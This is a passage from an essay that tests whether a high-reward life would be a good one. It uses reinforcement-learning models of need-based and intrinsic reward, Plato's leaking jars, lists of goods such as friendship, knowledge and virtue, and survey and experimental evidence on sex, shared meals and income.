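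Under this model, two people who start and finish with the same needs get the same total reward, even if one nearly starves every winter and the other is always comfortable. The highest possible total is D(0), the drive at the start, so if we count from birth, a person's total can never exceed the level of need they were born with.

Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards if seeking reward is to keep them healthy. With discounting, the drives no longer cancel exactly. The first reward contains −D(1) and the second contains +γD(1), which leaves −(1−γ)D(1). The same thing happens at each later step, so the total is

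G = D(0) − (1−γ)[D(1) + γD(2) + γ²D(3) + …]

This holds if the person ends with no unmet needs, or if the sum goes on forever and the drive stays bounded. The man who sought company first had a drive of 6 after one step and 0 after two, so his total is 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 9.4, which matches the table.

For a person with a given starting drive, G rises only if the bracketed sum falls. That sum adds up all later drives, giving earlier ones more weight, so maximising reward is equivalent to minimising need. The sum cannot fall below zero, and it reaches zero only if the person removes every need in the first step and none returns. G then equals D(0), and the reward at every step after the first is zero.

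Nobody could live like that, because bodies keep using food and losing heat. The best achievable life keeps needs from getting very large, which involves some planning and even some temporary discomfort. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its setpoint but helps control an infection, so the total deviation over time is smaller.

Animals can also learn to prepare for a disturbance. In an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980), animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. On the first day the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days the drop disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents learn to do the same because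 it reduces the discounted sum of drives.

The highest-scoring person on this model therefore eats before getting very hungry, puts on a coat before going out in the cold, and sees people often enough not to feel lonely. This life is much better than sixteen hours a day of a single activity, because it makes room for every need and does not require extreme amounts of anything. But once those needs are met, nothing else the person does can add to the score.

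### Second helpings and sweet drinks

Eating without any need for food lowers the score. If the man from the example has met both his needs and then eats 3 units past the setpoint, his drive rises from 0 to 3 and his reward is −3. For someone who needs 6 units of food and nothing else, a meal of 6 units gives a reward of 6, a meal of 9 gives 3, a meal of 12 gives 0, and a meal of 15 gives −3.

This makes it hard to explain why people eat dessert. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour comes from liking something, whether or not it brings a person closer to a setpoint. Their examples include taking another bite of dessert when full and staying at a party after the social duties are over. Keramati and Gutkin deal with very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, which does not depend on need:

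r = D(t) − D(t+1) + T

In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, hungry agents with ordinary food ate until they reached the setpoint. Agents with tastier food that had the same number of calories ended up above the setpoint and stayed there. The researchers present this as a model of irrational overeating and suggest that it could lead to obesity.

The bonus has a large effect on which life scores highest. Without discounting, the drives still cancel, but the bonuses do not, so the total is

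D(0) − D(T_end) + T × (number of treats)

Here T_end is the last step of the life. A person could now raise the total without limit by having more treats, as long as their body eventually used up the extra energy. So even a small bonus brings back the endless repetition we found with fixed rewards. The quiet life has the highest score only if all reward comes from relieving needs.

A mistake about what food contains can have a similar effect. Keramati and Gutkin treat taste as an estimate of a food's benefit, so animals in their model receive a reward for the estimated fall in drive, though only the actual nutrients change their bodies. This is how the model explains the appeal of saccharin, which tastes as if it contained energy. Suppose a woman with a food deficit of 6 has a sweet drink with no calories, and her brain estimates that it will remove 2 units. She gets a reward of 6 − 4 = 2,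 but her deficit is still 6, so the next glass gives her another 2. A hundred glasses would give her 200 points and leave her as hungry as before, while a full meal would give her only 6.

Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that maximising reward keeps the body stable only if the estimates are correct on average. They also acknowledge that animals may learn to correct wrong estimates, in which case the drink would lose its appeal. But while the error lasted, the woman would score highest by continuing to drink and not eating.

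### Starting out hungry

Even without such errors, the need-based model has trouble comparing different people. Suppose Anna starts with a drive of 10 and immediately satisfies all her needs, while Ben starts with no needs and never develops any. Anna's total is 10 and Ben's is 0. Even if Anna stays hungry and lonely for ten steps before getting relief, her discounted total is 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, still higher than Ben's. On the strong claim that well-being consists in reward, Anna would have the better life, even though Ben never lacked anything.

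A defender might reply that we started counting too late. This is a good reply if Anna was well fed before she became hungry, because she must have lost 10 points when she lost her food, and counting that loss would leave her no better off than Ben. But if she was born hungry, there is no earlier loss to count.

The proof that maximising reward minimises need does not support comparisons between people, because it compares courses of action for one person with a given starting drive, D(0). Since D(0) is the same for every course of action, it does not affect which is best. Two people may have different starting drives, and the one with greater needs has more reward available because reward in this model measures improvement, even though a life can go well without improving.

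We might therefore measure welfare by the drive itself, so that a person is better off the lower their drive is. Ben would then do better than Anna, as he should. We could also stop discounting, which seems hard to justify when judging a whole life, since hunger at sixty is presumably as bad as hunger at twenty. But measuring welfare by drive treats well-being as the absence of unmet needs, and reward would matter only as a sign that those needs were shrinking.

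The model at least sensibly gives no net reward for creating a need in order to relieve it. If Ben skips lunch to enjoy his dinner more, his drive might go from 0 to 5 and back to 0. Without discounting, he loses 5 points and then gains 5. With γ = 0.9, he ends up half a point worse off, because the loss comes first. Yet many people skip lunch before a special dinner and think it worthwhile. They may be mistaken, but more likely a good dinner offers something besides relief from hunger.

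### The leaking jars

In Plato's *Gorgias* (493–494), Socrates and Callicles disagree about whether it is better to have one's needs satisfied or to go on satisfying them. Callicles thinks the best life is one of having unrestrained desires and fulfilling them. Socrates answers with two stories about jars. In the first, thoughtless people in Hades carry water in a sieve to a leaking jar. In the second, two men own jars of wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to obtain. One man's jars are sound, so he can relax once they are full. The other man's jars leak, and he has to refill them day and night to avoid terrible pain.

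Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, argues that the stories help Socrates find out what Callicles really believes. Callicles does answer them clearly, saying that a man whose jars are full no longer has any pleasure and lives like a stone, because living pleasantly consists in having as much as possible flow in.

We can score the two men with both models. Suppose the leaky jars lose 5 units of wine one day, their owner refills them the next, and this repeats for 200 days. Callicles counts only the wine that flows in, a total of 500 units. This is in effect the fixed-reward model, since each unit counts the same however much wine the man already has. Under the need-based model, he loses 5 points with each leak and regains them with each refill, so his undiscounted total is 0. The man whose jars stay full also scores 0.

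A tie should satisfy neither Socrates nor Callicles. Discounting puts the man with sound jars ahead, as Socrates wants, but only slightly. With γ = 0.9, leaking and refilling forever would total about −2.6, compared with 0 for the man with sound jars. That is a small difference for a life that Socrates describes as constant work under the threat of terrible pain.

Callicles's remark about the stone is a serious problem for the reward account. On the need-based model, the man with full jars gets no reward from day to day, and neither does a stone. Socrates could reply that having what one needs is good in itself, even if nothing more flows in. This is plausible, but it requires measuring well-being by how full the jars are rather than by how much reward their owner receives.

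### From needs to goals

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people have setpoints for much more than food and warmth. In their view, people learn new ones for things like financial stability, moral worth and professional status. Reward is then the progress a person makes towards all their setpoints taken together:

R(t+1) = δ(t) − δ(t+1)

Here δ (delta) is the person's distance from their goals, not the prediction error it stood for earlier. The equation has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's but covers goals as well as bodily needs. Juechems and Summerfield say that people ultimately try to keep all their goals in equilibrium, and that this state is popularly called "wellbeing".

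Juechems and Summerfield give the example of a student choosing a career. In a standard reinforcement learning model, she would have to search through an enormous number of possible futures for the most rewarding one. They think it more likely that she first decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal, such as studying for exams instead of seeing friends. They also cite Camerer and colleagues (1997), who found that taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on busy days. This suggests that people can have a setpoint even for money, though Juechems and Summerfield admit that getting richer does not always make people want money less.

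*A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2019) tested how people balance two goals. Participants in a brain scanner managed an initially empty virtual zoo. On each trial, they chose between offers of different numbers of lions and elephants. Their pay depended on how many they had of the scarcer animal, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned them 2 units. Another lion would have raised the payment to 3, but another elephant would have added nothing.

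The participants gave about equal weight to the imbalance in their zoo and the numbers of animals on offer. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, correlated with how far a choice corrected the imbalance, but not with the total number of animals the participant received. Activity in part of the nearby anterior cingulate cortex correlated with the size of the imbalance.

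The brain results fit the theory fairly well, but the choices are weak evidence about whether people naturally seek balance, because the payment rule made balance profitable. Anyone who wanted more money had a reason to choose the scarcer animal. Juechems and Summerfield mention a related limitation, that both animals were ultimately worth money. They also describe an animal experiment by Wike and Barrientos (1958), in which a cue linked to both food and water became more valuable than a cue linked to only one of them. This is better evidence in one respect, because no payment rule gave the animals a reason to value a mixture.

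If goals count towards the score, the result depends heavily on how we treat the moment when someone acquires one. Suppose a woman with no unmet needs decides to climb a mountain, which puts her 5 units away from her goal. If the increase in distance counts as a loss, she loses 5 points when she decides and regains them at the summit. The climb adds nothing to her total, and discounting makes her slightly worse off, so under this rule someone with no unmet needs should never take up a goal.

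Perhaps, then, acquiring a goal should not subtract points. The woman would gain 5 points from her climb, but she could gain the same from any other goal that started 5 units away. Someone who adopted and achieved a string of pointless goals could outscore someone who spent thirty years on one difficult and worthwhile project.

The reward account avoids this choice by leaving out learned goals. Juechems and Summerfield agree that the setpoints for food and water are innate, but say they do not know how people acquire the others. Goals may start as means to simpler ones, or people may pick them up from friends and advertising, and the process is probably partly arbitrary.

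## Whether friendship, knowledge and achievement would be included

If acquired goals do not count, friendship, knowledge and achievement can raise a life's score only through innate rewards. Butlin compares a high-reward life with a list of goods from the philosopher Guy Fletcher to see how much of a good life innate rewards would bring. The list includes experiences (pleasure, happiness and aesthetic experience) and two social goods, friendship and virtue. The rest are "perfectionist" goods, which involve using human abilities well: knowledge, achievement, developed abilities, rational activity, and excellence in play, work and agency.

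A high-reward life contains one of these goods if nobody could score near the top without it. It allows the good if having it makes no difference to the score, and lacks it if pursuing it would reduce reward. A good that brings no reward is therefore allowed only when the person has spare time. If rewards are fixed, the person never has any, because an hour of philosophy replaces an hour of a rewarded activity. On the need-based model, a person whose needs are met has free time, and spending it on philosophy scores the same as doing nothing.

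| Good | In a high-reward life? | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Probably contained | Whether rewarding events are also pleasant |
| Happiness | Probably contained | Whether the rest of the life goes well |
| Aesthetic experience | Contained while the work is new | Whether progress in learning is an innate reward |
| Friendship | Contained or merely allowed | Whether substitutes give the same rewards |
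| Virtue | Allowed, but lacking where it costs reward | Whether approval is an innate reward, and what people approve of |
| Knowledge | Contained, on any subject | Whether progress in learning is an innate reward |
| Achievement | Contained, but possibly trivial | Whether success at a goal is an innate reward |
| Developed abilities | Contained while they are improving | Whether getting better at things is an innate reward |
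| Rational activity | Contained as a means | How much planning it takes to get the other rewards |
| Excellence | Allowed, but often lacking | Whether reward follows skill or only improvement |

Butlin expects happiness to follow if the life is good in other ways, so the happiness row depends on the others. Pleasure is harder to place because its relationship to reward is uncertain. In slides for a separate talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin starts from the idea that pleasant and unpleasant experiences represent things as good or bad. That would make them similar to reward signals, but not necessarily the same.

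### Real friends and substitutes

Butlin's case for the social goods rests on the supposition that people can get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships. If so, a high-reward life would include good relationships as well as plenty of food and little physical suffering, and Butlin thinks it would be good in important ways. He does not argue for the supposition, and there are reasons to doubt it.

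A reward function responds to things the brain can detect. When a friend visits, these include a familiar face, a hand on the shoulder, laughter and signs of attention. Friendship also involves things the brain cannot detect directly, such as whether the friend would help in a crisis. Anything that supplied only the detectable parts could therefore bring the reward without the friendship.

Harlow's cloth mother comforted infant monkeys without having any feelings for them. Human adults have more elaborate substitutes for companionship. A man who watches the same talk-show host every night sees a familiar face turned towards him and may come to think of the host as a friend, although the host has never heard of him. A chatbot can also reply to him at any hour and use his sister's name. Tomova's team did not let participants read fiction during their day alone, presumably because they thought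 fictional characters might make them less lonely.

Pornography is a partial substitute for sex. If the innate reward is a bodily sensation, people can get it alone, and if the sight of an attractive body is rewarding in itself, a screen can provide that too. Pornography cannot provide a partner's touch or company, so how well it could replace a partner depends on how much of the reward comes from those.

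A substitute can displace a friend even if it gives less reward per hour. Suppose an hour with a friend gives a reward of 5 and an hour with a chatbot gives 4. If someone has four hours free and would spend one of them travelling to see the friend, the visit gives 15 and staying at home with the chatbot gives 16. Friends also need help when they fall ill or move house. With fixed rewards, these demands count against friendship, though many people would say that helping is part of what makes a friendship worth having.

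On the need-based model, a friend adds nothing to the man's score if the chatbot really relieves his loneliness. If it only seems to, the chatbot is like the sweet drink with no calories. He gets a reward each evening for relief that never comes, so his score rises while he stays lonely. Real friends become necessary only if his brain detects the error and the chatbot stops being rewarding. Butlin's supposition therefore depends partly on whether brains correct this kind of error.

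A defender could say that some social rewards depend on what people believe as well as on what they see and hear. Someone who found out that a friendly caller was reading from a script would probably enjoy the calls less. But the reward then depends on believing that the friendship is real, and that belief can be false. A widow whose new companion is after her savings gets the full reward until she finds out.

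A better defence is that real friends are an unusually good source of reward in ordinary conditions. They satisfy several needs at once, as the dinner party did, and there is always more to find out about them. This may support the weak claim that reward is a usable indicator of well-being, at least while substitutes are poor. But it gives nobody a reason to keep any particular friend. Butlin classes specific friendships as things people learn to value. A woman who replaced all her friends each year with equally pleasant people would score as well as a woman who kept hers for forty years, and perhaps better, since new people offer more novelty.

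### Learning as a reward

Butlin thinks the perfectionist goods are the most likely to be missing from a high-reward life. But he cites psychologists such as Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who hold that people are intrinsically motivated to learn, explore, play and achieve goals, that is, to do these things for the satisfaction of doing them. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* contrasts a student who does maths homework because it is interesting with a classmate who does it for the grade.

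Intrinsic motivation need not be innate, since the man in the chess club had to learn to love the game. For knowledge to count on the reward account, something about learning must be innately rewarding. The psychologist Robert White argued that it is, because needs such as food, sex and physical safety cannot explain how much animals, especially people, explore. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, agree and say experiments have shown that exploration is a built-in primary reward. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, suggest that evolution might favour curiosity because people live in an open-ended world and constantly meet things that nobody could have prepared them for. The simulated agents that did better because they liked opening boxes fit this explanation.

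It is harder to say which feature of learning is rewarding. One simple idea is that surprise is rewarding. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its error. (This error can concern any observation, whereas δ is an error in predicting reward.) Such an agent will explore until it finds a television showing static, then stay there for good, because nobody can predict the next pattern of dots and so the error stays large. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot with the same problem, which might keep running fast into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

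Rewarding progress instead of error avoids this. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple formula for learning progress:

r = ‖f_old(s, a) − s′‖ − ‖f_new(s, a) − s′‖

Here f is the agent's model of the world, which predicts the next state from the current state s and the action a. The state that actually followed is s′, and the double bars measure the distance between s′ and a prediction. The agent predicts the next state, observes s′, updates its model and then predicts again from the same s and a. Its reward is how much the error shrank.

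Suppose a woman spends four sessions on each of three activities, and we measure her average error in each session on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Activity | Error in each session | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Reciting times tables she already knows | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Telling birds apart by their songs | 10, 6, 3, 2 | 21 | 8 |

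An agent rewarded for error would choose the static, while one rewarded for progress would choose the birds. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the computer scientist who developed the theory behind rewarding progress, compares static with a completely dark room. Static is impossible to predict and the dark room soon becomes perfectly predictable, so both are boring because neither leaves anything to learn.

The rewards in the progress column add up in the same way as those for relieving needs. The woman's rewards between sessions are 4, 3 and 1, and their sum is her first error minus her last. She cannot get more than 10 from the birdsongs, however she learns them. If she forgets them, her errors rise again, and in models of the kind that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, rising errors give a negative reward, so she gains nothing overall by forgetting a subject and relearning it. Learning differs from hunger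 because there are always more subjects. Callicles said that a man whose jars are full lives like a stone, but if learning is rewarding, that man can still raise his score by learning something new. His afternoons are then no longer free, so any good that brings no reward must once again compete for his time.

Oudeyer and colleagues built this reward into a robot. They measured progress separately for each kind of activity, because otherwise the robot could earn reward by switching from a difficult activity to an easy one, which would reduce its errors without any learning. Within each kind of activity, their program averages the errors over about 25 recent attempts and rewards the robot if that average is lower than it was 15 attempts earlier. When they put a robot on a baby's play mat with some objects, it began with things that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those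 it could not learn at all. Children develop in a similar order, which suggests that they might have a similar reward, but the robot behaved this way because its builders gave it the reward.

### Monkeys that wanted to know

More direct evidence comes from macaque monkeys. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) offered monkeys drinks of water that varied in size, and the monkeys preferred to find out the size in advance. Dopamine neurons that respond to the prospect of water also signalled this preference.

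*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes a related experiment in more detail. Monkeys chose among three coloured targets by looking at one. After choosing the first target, they always saw a shape that showed whether a big or a small drink was coming. After the second, they saw an informative shape half the time and a random one otherwise. After the third, the shape was always random. They strongly preferred the first target to the second and the second to the third.

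An agent that cared only about water would have no reason to choose this way. Suppose a big drink is worth 10 and a small one 2, and they are equally likely, so the agent expects 6. A shape that signals the big drink raises its expectation by 4, and one that signals the small drink lowers it by 4, so the information is worth nothing on average. The monkeys' preference must therefore come from something else, possibly an innate reward for information.

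*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* proposes the other explanation, that the monkeys enjoy looking forward to a drink and that surprising good news makes them enjoy this anticipation more. If so, they want the information because of the water, as someone might want to know early about a pay rise. Even on the first explanation, the information they wanted was the size of their next drink. The experiment makes it more likely that brains treat some information as rewarding, but it is only weak evidence for an innate love of history or physics.

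### Trivial and false discoveries

If progress in learning is an innate reward, Butlin can say that a high-reward life would involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities. But the reward depends on how fast people learn, regardless of whether the subject is important. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, illustrates his theory with an agent in a world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains noise. The agent's best policy is to keep opening red boxes. The equivalent for a person would be an app with an endless supply of new puzzles that are never very hard.

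Belikov calls a version of this problem "camping on a toy", and thinks all the information-based rewards he considers are vulnerable to it. An agent rewarded for each new piece of information could roll a die forever, since every roll gives it new information. Rewarding learning progress instead rules out the die, because the agent never gets better at predicting it, but does not rule out the puzzles. Belikov's remedy is to make energy scarce, and he observes that even people addicted to video games eventually have to stop. Hunger would interrupt the person with the puzzle app, but they could go back to it after eating.

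Schmidhuber partly answers this. In his version of the theory, the reward is the number of bits by which a discovery shortens the agent's description of everything it has observed. Discovering Newton's law of gravity would bring an enormous reward because a short formula covers every falling apple, while solving a puzzle shortens the description of only that puzzle. This favors deep, general knowledge over trivia, though a person could solve a great many puzzles in the ten years it might take to master a difficult science. Knowledge can also be important without being general. A mother who finds out why her son has stopped speaking to her has learned something that matters a great deal to her, even though it explains almost nothing else.

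Another difficulty is that the reward is only for acquiring knowledge. An expert who has known everything about beetles for twenty years gets no reward for it, but objective list theorists think having the knowledge is good for her.

The same thing happens with art. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber proposes that something is beautiful to a person if their brain can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. Only interest brings reward. He says that a listener choosing the next song should avoid both the one he has just heard ten times and one so strange that he can find no pattern in it. This is sensible advice for an evening. Over a lifetime, it implies that a sonata someone has loved since childhood, and knows by heart, adds nothing to her score. (Schmidhuber sets aside the pleasure of a song that reminds her of her first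 kiss, which he explains by other rewards.)

An agent could also be rewarded for coming to believe something false. In the formula, the agent compares its predictions with what actually happened, which ties its beliefs to the facts to some extent. But people cannot check a new idea against everything they have ever observed, and Schmidhuber says that the artificial systems built so far have also checked only part of the record. Suppose a man takes up a conspiracy theory and remembers mainly the headlines that fit it. He will think he understands more every week. If his brain rewards this apparent progress, he will get as much reward as someone who is learning real history, and perhaps more, because real history is full of facts that do not fit neatly together. Apparent progress would then usually be a reliable sign of knowledge, as sweetness is of energy, but it would be rewarding even when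 it was wrong.

### Getting better and being good

*Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes a class of intrinsic motivation based on competence, a person's ability to change the world by acting on it. In some models, the agent estimates its chance of reaching a goal and is highly motivated when that chance is low or rising. Oudeyer and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, which holds that people find activities most rewarding when they are slightly beyond their skill.

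This suggests that a high-reward life would contain a lot of improvement but probably not much excellence. A violinist improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so someone who switched from the violin to pottery after a year, and to judo a year later, would keep improving quickly. She would receive more reward than a woman who practised the violin for thirty years and became superb at it. Butlin suggests that other innate rewards may explain other parts of intrinsic motivation, so that the high-reward life would involve achievement and excellence too. That is possible, but he does not say what those rewards are. A reward for succeeding at goals would add achievements, but not necessarily worthwhile ones, since finishing a crossword is also success at a goal.

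Virtue is the most serious omission, and Butlin's poster lists it but does not discuss it further. A man who gets his meals, lovers and friends by lying scores as high as an honest man who has the same ones, and higher if lying gets him more.

One reply is that people innately want others to approve of them. A discussion under the online essay *6 reasons why alignment is hard discourse seems alien to…* attributes the pursuit of prestige mainly to a social drive called "Approval Reward". With such a drive, cruelty and cheating would usually reduce a person's reward, because other people dislike them. But approval depends on the company a person keeps, and a member of a violent gang may earn it by hurting people. The same discussion suggests that the drive is very weak in one type of sociopath. On the reward account, such a person would lose nothing by lacking a conscience, as long as he was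 not caught.

The best reply is that virtue may not belong on Fletcher's list, because being good is different from being well off. If a kind woman is no better off for being kind, a measure of her welfare ought to ignore her kindness. Hedonists can say this about anyone whose virtue brings no pleasure, and Butlin can say it too, because he uses the list only as a rule of thumb. This reply does not justify leaving out friendship or knowledge, because many more people would count those as benefits to the person who has them.

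Friendship also depends on virtue, because real friends eventually leave someone who lies to them or never helps. If high social reward requires real friends, then a high-reward life needs at least enough honesty and kindness to keep them or keep replacing them. This would not apply if chatbots could provide the same reward, since they don't leave however badly the user behaves.

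## Evidence on lives with more food, sex and company

Some people get much more food, sex and company than others, and researchers have asked them how their lives are going. If reward is a usable indicator of well-being, as the weak claim holds, people who get more of these things should usually be better off, at least within the ordinary range.

Nobody can yet measure how much innate reward a person gets, so researchers count occasions instead, such as how often a couple has sex. To measure well-being, they ask people either about their feelings, such as how happy or sad they were yesterday, or for a judgement of their lives, such as where they would place them on a ladder from 0 to 10. An article on the website Replication Index warns against combining the two, because questions about feelings come from the hedonist tradition, while questions about satisfaction let people judge their lives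 by their own criteria.

A hedonist can treat reports of feelings as rough measurements of well-being. People's judgements of their lives are more useful to desire theorists, because these judgements should partly reflect whether people are getting what they want. But a man who wants a faithful wife above all may rate his life a 9 because he doesn't know about her affair, and a desire theorist would say his rating is too high.

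### Feelings over a single day

In *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (2004), Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues asked 909 employed women in Texas to divide the previous day into episodes. For each episode, the women recorded what they were doing and who was with them, and rated how strongly they felt various emotions from 0 to 6. Net affect is the average rating of three positive emotions minus the average rating of six negative ones.

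| Activity | Women who did it that day | Net affect | Time when the strongest feeling was negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 12% | 4.83 | 4% |
| Socialising after work | 49% | 4.15 | 7% |
| Relaxing | 77% | 3.96 | 8% |
| Dinner | 69% | 3.94 | 7% |
| Childcare | 36% | 2.99 | 20% |
| Working | 100% | 2.68 | 21% |
| Morning commute | 68% | 2.09 | 29% |

Sex, company and food all come near the top, as we would expect from the reward account. Company even seemed to help with commuting, since women who travelled with someone felt about as good on the way as they did over the whole day. But relaxing, which is not on the short list of primary rewards, did as well as dinner.

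The women in the sample spent an average of about 14 minutes a day on sex, and their ratings do not show how they would have felt about a third hour. The net affect column therefore cannot be read as fixed hourly rewards. The women also mostly chose when to have sex or see friends, and may have done so when they were already in a good mood. The sample was not random, and people who reconstruct a day from memory may partly report how pleasant they expect an activity to be.

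### More sex

The diaries cover one day, so they cannot show whether people who regularly have more sex have better lives. Earlier surveys had found that people who have more sex are happier. Muise, Schimmack and Impett (2015), in *Sexual Frequency Predicts Greater Well-Being, But More is Not Always Better*, tested whether this link holds at high frequencies.

Their largest dataset came from 25,510 American adults who answered a national survey between 1989 and 2012. Among those in relationships, people who had sex more often were slightly happier, but only up to about once a week. Above that frequency, the estimated link was almost exactly zero. The happiness question had only three possible answers, so it could easily have missed small differences.

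Muise and colleagues then used a better measure of life satisfaction with 335 people in relationships, recruited online. The link again disappeared among people who had sex more than once a week. Below that frequency, it was quite large. People who had sex weekly were 0.91 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives than those who had it less than once a month. By comparison, the difference in satisfaction between people with household incomes of $50,000–75,000 and those with $15,000–25,000 was 0.42 standard deviations. Both estimates are imprecise because the sample was small.

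The third dataset covered 2,400 married couples for up to 14 years. Satisfaction with the marriage levelled off at about the same frequency, but the evidence that happiness did too was not statistically significant. So the case for a limit at once a week is stronger for marital satisfaction than for happiness.

None of this shows that sex makes people happier. In the online sample, the link between sex and life satisfaction disappeared after adjustment for relationship satisfaction. Sex may improve relationships, which in turn improve lives, but the data also fitted the reverse explanation, that people who are satisfied with their lives get on better with their partners and therefore have more sex.

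Loewenstein, Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015), in *Does Increased Sexual Frequency Enhance Happiness?*, ran an experiment with 64 married couples aged 35 to 65. They picked 35 couples at random and asked them to double how often they had sex, and gave the other 29 no instructions. Both partners filled in a questionnaire every morning for about three months. The researchers paid them for the questionnaires, not for having sex.

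The couples who had been asked to double their frequency had sex about 40% more often than the others. Their mood was about 0.2 standard deviations worse, and the biggest differences were in how energetic or tired they felt. But the groups were not well matched, and the difference in mood was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for length of marriage. The experiment gives no good reason to think that more sex makes people unhappy, but it shows no sign of a benefit either.

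The couples who were trying to have more sex also wanted it less and enjoyed it less. Loewenstein and colleagues think the instruction turned sex from a pleasure into something closer to a duty. In support of this, they found that the groups still differed in mood after adjusting for how much sex the couples had. They conclude that they tested the effect of *asking* couples to have more sex, which is narrower than the question they started with.

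These couples seem to have got more reward from sex overall, even though they enjoyed it less. Average enjoyment was about 6.1 in the control group and 5.6 in the other. If reward were proportional to enjoyment, 40% more sex at the lower level would give 1.4 × 5.6 / 6.1, or about 1.29 times as much reward from sex. This calculation is rough, since a rating of 6 need not mean twice as much reward as a rating of 3. Still, rather than argue that lower enjoyment cancelled out the extra sex, a defender of the reward account would do better to argue that the pressure of having a target made other parts of the couples' lives less rewarding.

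The couples also started out having sex between five and six times a month, slightly more than once a week, so Muise and colleagues would predict little benefit from more sex. Couples who had sex less than once a month might have gained more, but the experiment excluded them. Krishnamurti still thinks there is room for improvement. She suggests in a Carnegie Mellon University press release that the desire for sex fades faster than the enjoyment of it, so couples might do well to work on desire rather than frequency.

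### Shared meals

There is much more data on company, especially at meals. *Sharing meals with others* (De Neve, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) used surveys of more than 150,000 people in 142 countries and territories. Respondents reported how many lunches and how many dinners they had eaten with someone they knew in the past seven days, so the maximum was 14 shared meals.

People who had shared no meals rated their lives at 4.9 out of 10 on average. Those who had shared one meal averaged 5.2, and the ratings then rose unevenly to a peak of 6.1 among people who had shared 13. The first shared meal went with an increase of 0.3, and the next twelve with an average increase of 0.075 each. This is roughly what we would expect if company relieves a need, except that the ratings keep rising almost to the top of the range of shared meals. If people reach a point where they have enough company, it seems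 to lie beyond a dozen shared meals a week.

Richer people and people with jobs might share more meals and also be happier for other reasons. De Neve and colleagues therefore controlled for income, employment, age, education, household size and whether people had been unable to afford food. The link between shared meals and wellbeing remained in almost every region, although in East Asia it was weak for positive feelings and life ratings. Worldwide, the number of meals people shared predicted their positive feelings better than income and unemployment combined.

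Even so, happy people may get more invitations to meals. The first chapter of the World Happiness Report (2025), which published this research, refers to the "strong impact" of sharing meals, but De Neve and colleagues say they cannot tell which way the causation runs. They also could not account for skipped meals. Someone who goes without lunch because there is no food cannot share it, so some of the apparent effect of company may be an effect of hunger. The questions also did not cover how good the company was. Some respondents in South and East Asia may not have counted family members as people they "know", which would make the numbers for those regions too low.

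The results are better evidence about company than about food, since people who eat alone still eat. People who share more meals also report enjoying their food more, which suggests that the two rewards complement each other. But a lunch with a friend includes conversation, and often affection and a shared history, as well as whatever the innate reward for company turns out to be. We can't learn which of these matters from a survey that counts lunches.

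### Basic needs and other needs

Most people in rich countries have enough to eat, so the effects of food are easiest to see in comparisons that include poor countries. *Wealth and happiness across the world* (Diener, 2010) used a worldwide survey to study income, which pays for food and shelter among other things. Well-being rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, so going from $5,000 to $10,000 a year would make as much difference as going from $50,000 to $100,000. Material prosperity better predicted how people judged their lives, while social and psychological prosperity better predicted positive feelings.

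Tay and Diener (2011), in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World*, found a similar division when they studied needs directly in about 60,000 people across 123 countries. Meeting basic needs, such as food and shelter, was most closely linked to how people judged their lives. Having social support and feeling respected were most closely linked to positive feelings. Negative feelings were linked mainly to unmet basic needs and unmet needs for respect and control over one's own life.

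How much food matters therefore depends partly on the theory of well-being. A desire theorist who relies on people's judgements of their lives will give it more weight than a hedonist who looks only at positive feelings, but a hedonist must also count negative feelings, which hunger makes worse. Respect and control over one's life are a problem for the reward account on either theory, because neither is clearly on the short list of primary rewards. Perhaps respect belongs there as a form of approval, but control is harder to include.

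Tay and Diener also found that the benefit of meeting one need depended little on whether a person's other needs were met. This counts somewhat against the version of the need-based model that uses straight-line distance, in which a meal is worth more to a hungry person who isn't lonely than to one who is. A version that adds up the deficits would fit better, although the surveys were much too crude to establish which formula is right.

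### When a reward is weak or missing

Another test of the reward account is to look at people who get little reward from something most people find rewarding. Asexual people, who feel little or no sexual attraction to others, may be an example. If their innate reward functions assign no reward to sex, going without it should not lower their welfare.

The two models of reward give different results for how well asexual people's lives can go compared with other people's. If rewards are fixed, an asexual woman has one fewer source of points. The ordinary day that scored 45 earlier included an hour of sex worth 8, which she could at best replace with an hour of eating worth 6. In the need-based model, she has one fewer need to satisfy, so she is at no disadvantage. The need-based result is much more plausible, because there is no reason to pity someone for lacking an interest in sex that she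 has never wanted.

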